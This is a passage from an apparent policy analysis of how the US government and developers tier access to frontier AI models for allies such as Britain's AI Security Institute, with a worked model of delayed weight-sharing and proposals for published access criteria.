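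The wider framework for testing models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of their briefings. Even if the framework includes a way to appeal, a rejected applicant would have no public text to rely on.

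### Access by nationality and by favour of the White House

In June, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut out everyone. Better identity checks would make that sorting possible, but they would not make nationality a good test of who should have access. An allied agency may employ a dual national or host an officer from another country, and it can learn more about that person from its own vetting than from a passport.

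American agencies were not guaranteed access either. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the agency's partial loss of access in late June. At the time, Anthropic was disputing its designation as a supply-chain risk, which had followed its quarrel with the Pentagon. If that dispute was the reason, some of the country's most heavily vetted staff lost a tool because of a disagreement with its supplier. An ally could meet every security requirement and still lose access the same way.

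### Britain's place in the queue

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models before release since 2023, through voluntary arrangements with developers. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

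About two weeks later, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), in City AM, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico had the story first, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. The American government may have made a choice that had looked like the company's, so the institute could not easily have known whose decision to challenge.

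A senior American official said the policy for every new frontier model was meant to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the model with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true if American testers had already examined that model.

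There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies go first. If a new model can break into the software that runs power stations, they can start repairs before more people have the model. But AISI's testers add little risk of theft if they use the model on the developer's machines, because they then need no copy of the weights. The two governments could also test at the same time. If the American review takes 30 days and the British one takes 14, this would take 30 days instead of 44. If the reviews ran one after the other, a developer in a hurry would be tempted to launch after the first and skip the second.

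On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

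Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI later published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it kept some access, though the results alone do not show that it tested the model before launch.

### Giving partners an older model

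An originating state can also delay sharing with some partners, so that they receive each model some months after the first users do. If a partner gets a copy of the weights, the delay reduces both the benefit to the partner and the damage from a theft, but by different amounts.

Suppose a new model starts with a six-month lead in hacking over the best open-weight model, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and that the lead shrinks steadily to nothing over those six months. The partner's extra benefit depends on how long it can use the model during that time and how far ahead the model still is. A three-month delay halves both the time and the average lead, so a quarter of the benefit remains.

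Delay reduces the expected damage from theft faster than it reduces the partner's benefit. Like the partner, a thief gets a smaller lead and less time to use it, but there are also fewer months in which a useful theft could happen. With half of the six months left, only an eighth of the expected damage remains. In general, if a share s of the six months is left, the partner keeps s² of the benefit and the group still bears s³ of the expected damage.

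| Delay | Extra benefit that remains | Expected damage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 69% | 58% |
| 2 months | 44% | 30% |
| 3 months | 25% | 13% |
| 4 months | 11% | 4% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |

A delay can therefore turn a net loss into a net gain. If copies of new models would bring 2 units of extra benefit a year and 2.5 units of expected loss, sharing them immediately would leave the alliance half a unit worse off. With a three-month delay, the benefit would be 0.5 units and the loss about 0.3. The gain is small, however, and the table leaves out damage that outlasts the model's lead.

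A partner could run a copy of an older model on its disconnected networks and use hosted access to the current model for everything else. This would suit a navy that needs reliable translation at sea but can leave the search for software flaws to an office on land.

Delaying hosted access is harder to justify, because hosted access creates no extra copy of the weights for a thief to steal. The delay is mainly meant to give the originating state's defenders a head start. Allies benefit when those defenders find flaws in commercial software, since everyone can install the fix. But nobody in Washington will search the systems that an allied government built for itself. A delay would postpone work like that of two British pilot projects, which Narayan said had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

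The length of the American head start seems to be partly the result of bargaining. A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with each model instead of 30, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). RUSI asks whether 30 days is the least that a cyber review requires or simply what the two sides could agree on. The 30 days are a maximum, so officials could release each model to partners as soon as its review is finished.

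### Moving up after an audit

The Diffusion Rule did not describe how a country could join its top group. An originating state could instead promise to move a partner up a tier when the partner passes a security audit.

But one audit is weak evidence. Suppose half of all applicants are well protected, with a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, and half are poorly protected, with a 20 per cent chance. Auditors who try to break in succeed against 70 per cent of the poorly protected applicants and 10 per cent of the well protected ones. Among applicants that pass, a quarter are still poorly protected, and the average annual chance of a breach is 6.5 per cent. If each applicant must withstand two independent attempts, only a tenth of those that pass are poorly protected, and the average falls to 3.8 per cent.

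Adding the second test means that more strong applicants fail, with 19 per cent failing at least one of the two. Those that fail should therefore be able to fix the problem and try again soon. A partner that fails because of one unpatched server may be ready within a month, while one with a poor vetting system may need years.

The order in which a partner gains access matters because some access is easier to revoke. A partner could start with a public model, then use restricted abilities through hosted inference, and only later receive a sealed machine. During the hosted stage, the developer could watch how the partner handled accounts and reported problems, and could still close those accounts. A full copy of the weights would come last, if at all, because reducing the partner's access later would not retrieve it.

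Each tier of access needs its own test. Passing an audit of its user accounts should not qualify a partner to hold the weights, because an agency may manage passwords well but lack a server room that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. Test results should also expire, since new staff, new buildings and new methods of attack can make an old pass misleading.

### Do the tiers follow security or political favour?

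RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers. A developer can vet experts more closely before giving them more access, offer them versions with and without safeguards, and control where they use the model. Tiers may also reassure governments that fear a model could become a weapon. RUSI objects to tiers without accountability and describes three harms.

The practical problem is fragmentation. Each developer sets its own terms, so an allied agency that one company trusts may have to start again with the next, and then satisfy the US government. Independent testers have a similar problem because nobody has agreed how much access they need. Even in the European Union, where the AI Act gives the AI Office published powers to evaluate models, the code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

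Exclusion affects every country outside the United States and may push some of them towards Chinese open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national programme already uses.

RUSI thinks the greater risk is capture, in which a government can shape what a company offers and to whom. Each developer negotiates alone, and giving officials early access can help it win government contracts. A company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse its requests. Common rules would not remove this pressure, but developers could cite them when resisting it.

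The case for tiers still holds despite these criticisms, because without tiers everyone would get the same access. Either the public would get the abilities that a cyber defence agency needs, or the agency would be limited to what is safe for the public. Restricted access also seems to have kept distillers away from the Mythos models.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that both security and politics shaped the tiers, and politics often had more influence on the timing. The concern about American infrastructure was real, and giving its defenders an early start was a sensible response to a powerful hacking model. But the official who explained the September request cited the companies' nationality and made no reported complaint about security at Britain's AISI. The reversal followed lobbying and a summit, and neither government announced that AISI had fixed anything. After meeting technology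 executives at the G7 summit in June, Trump also said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

Officials may have security reasons for some of this that they can't disclose. Political trust is also partly a security question, since a partner that intends to misuse a model is dangerous however well it protects the weights. But without published criteria, an ally that loses access cannot tell whether it needs to improve its security or its relations with the White House.

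### What published criteria would have to contain

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many of the US government's technical standards, publish criteria based on what an applicant does. For example, a company would qualify because it protects a power grid, not because of its personal connections to officials. RUSI starts from established security principles, such as giving users only the access they need for a task, and only until the task ends.

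For an alliance, the criteria would need to cover at least:

- the functions that qualify, such as defending government networks or testing a model's safeguards
- whether allied governments, and the foreign staff of approved organisations, may apply
- the security each tier requires, and how auditors will test it
- the abilities that each function unlocks
- how long access lasts, and what records the partner must keep or share
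- the grounds for suspension, the notice a partner will receive, and who hears an appeal

The hacking tests used to decide which models need restrictions can stay secret. Publishing them would help developers train their models to pass, and might teach attackers something. But a government can explain what it requires of a partner without disclosing how it tests a model, so the criteria for partners could be public even if the NSA's threshold remained classified.

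The NSA both sets that threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently, while officials still make the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess and already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

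They are less independent of the American government, which pays for them. An ally might accept their judgement of a model's hacking ability but want its own inspectors involved in a dispute about its security. A joint panel of cleared experts could hear these disputes without making secrets public.

The panel would have to work quickly. RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a lawsuit can take years, while the June withdrawal lasted 18 days. The criteria should therefore require a first decision within a few days and let a partner keep its existing access in the meantime, unless officials have evidence of an active breach.
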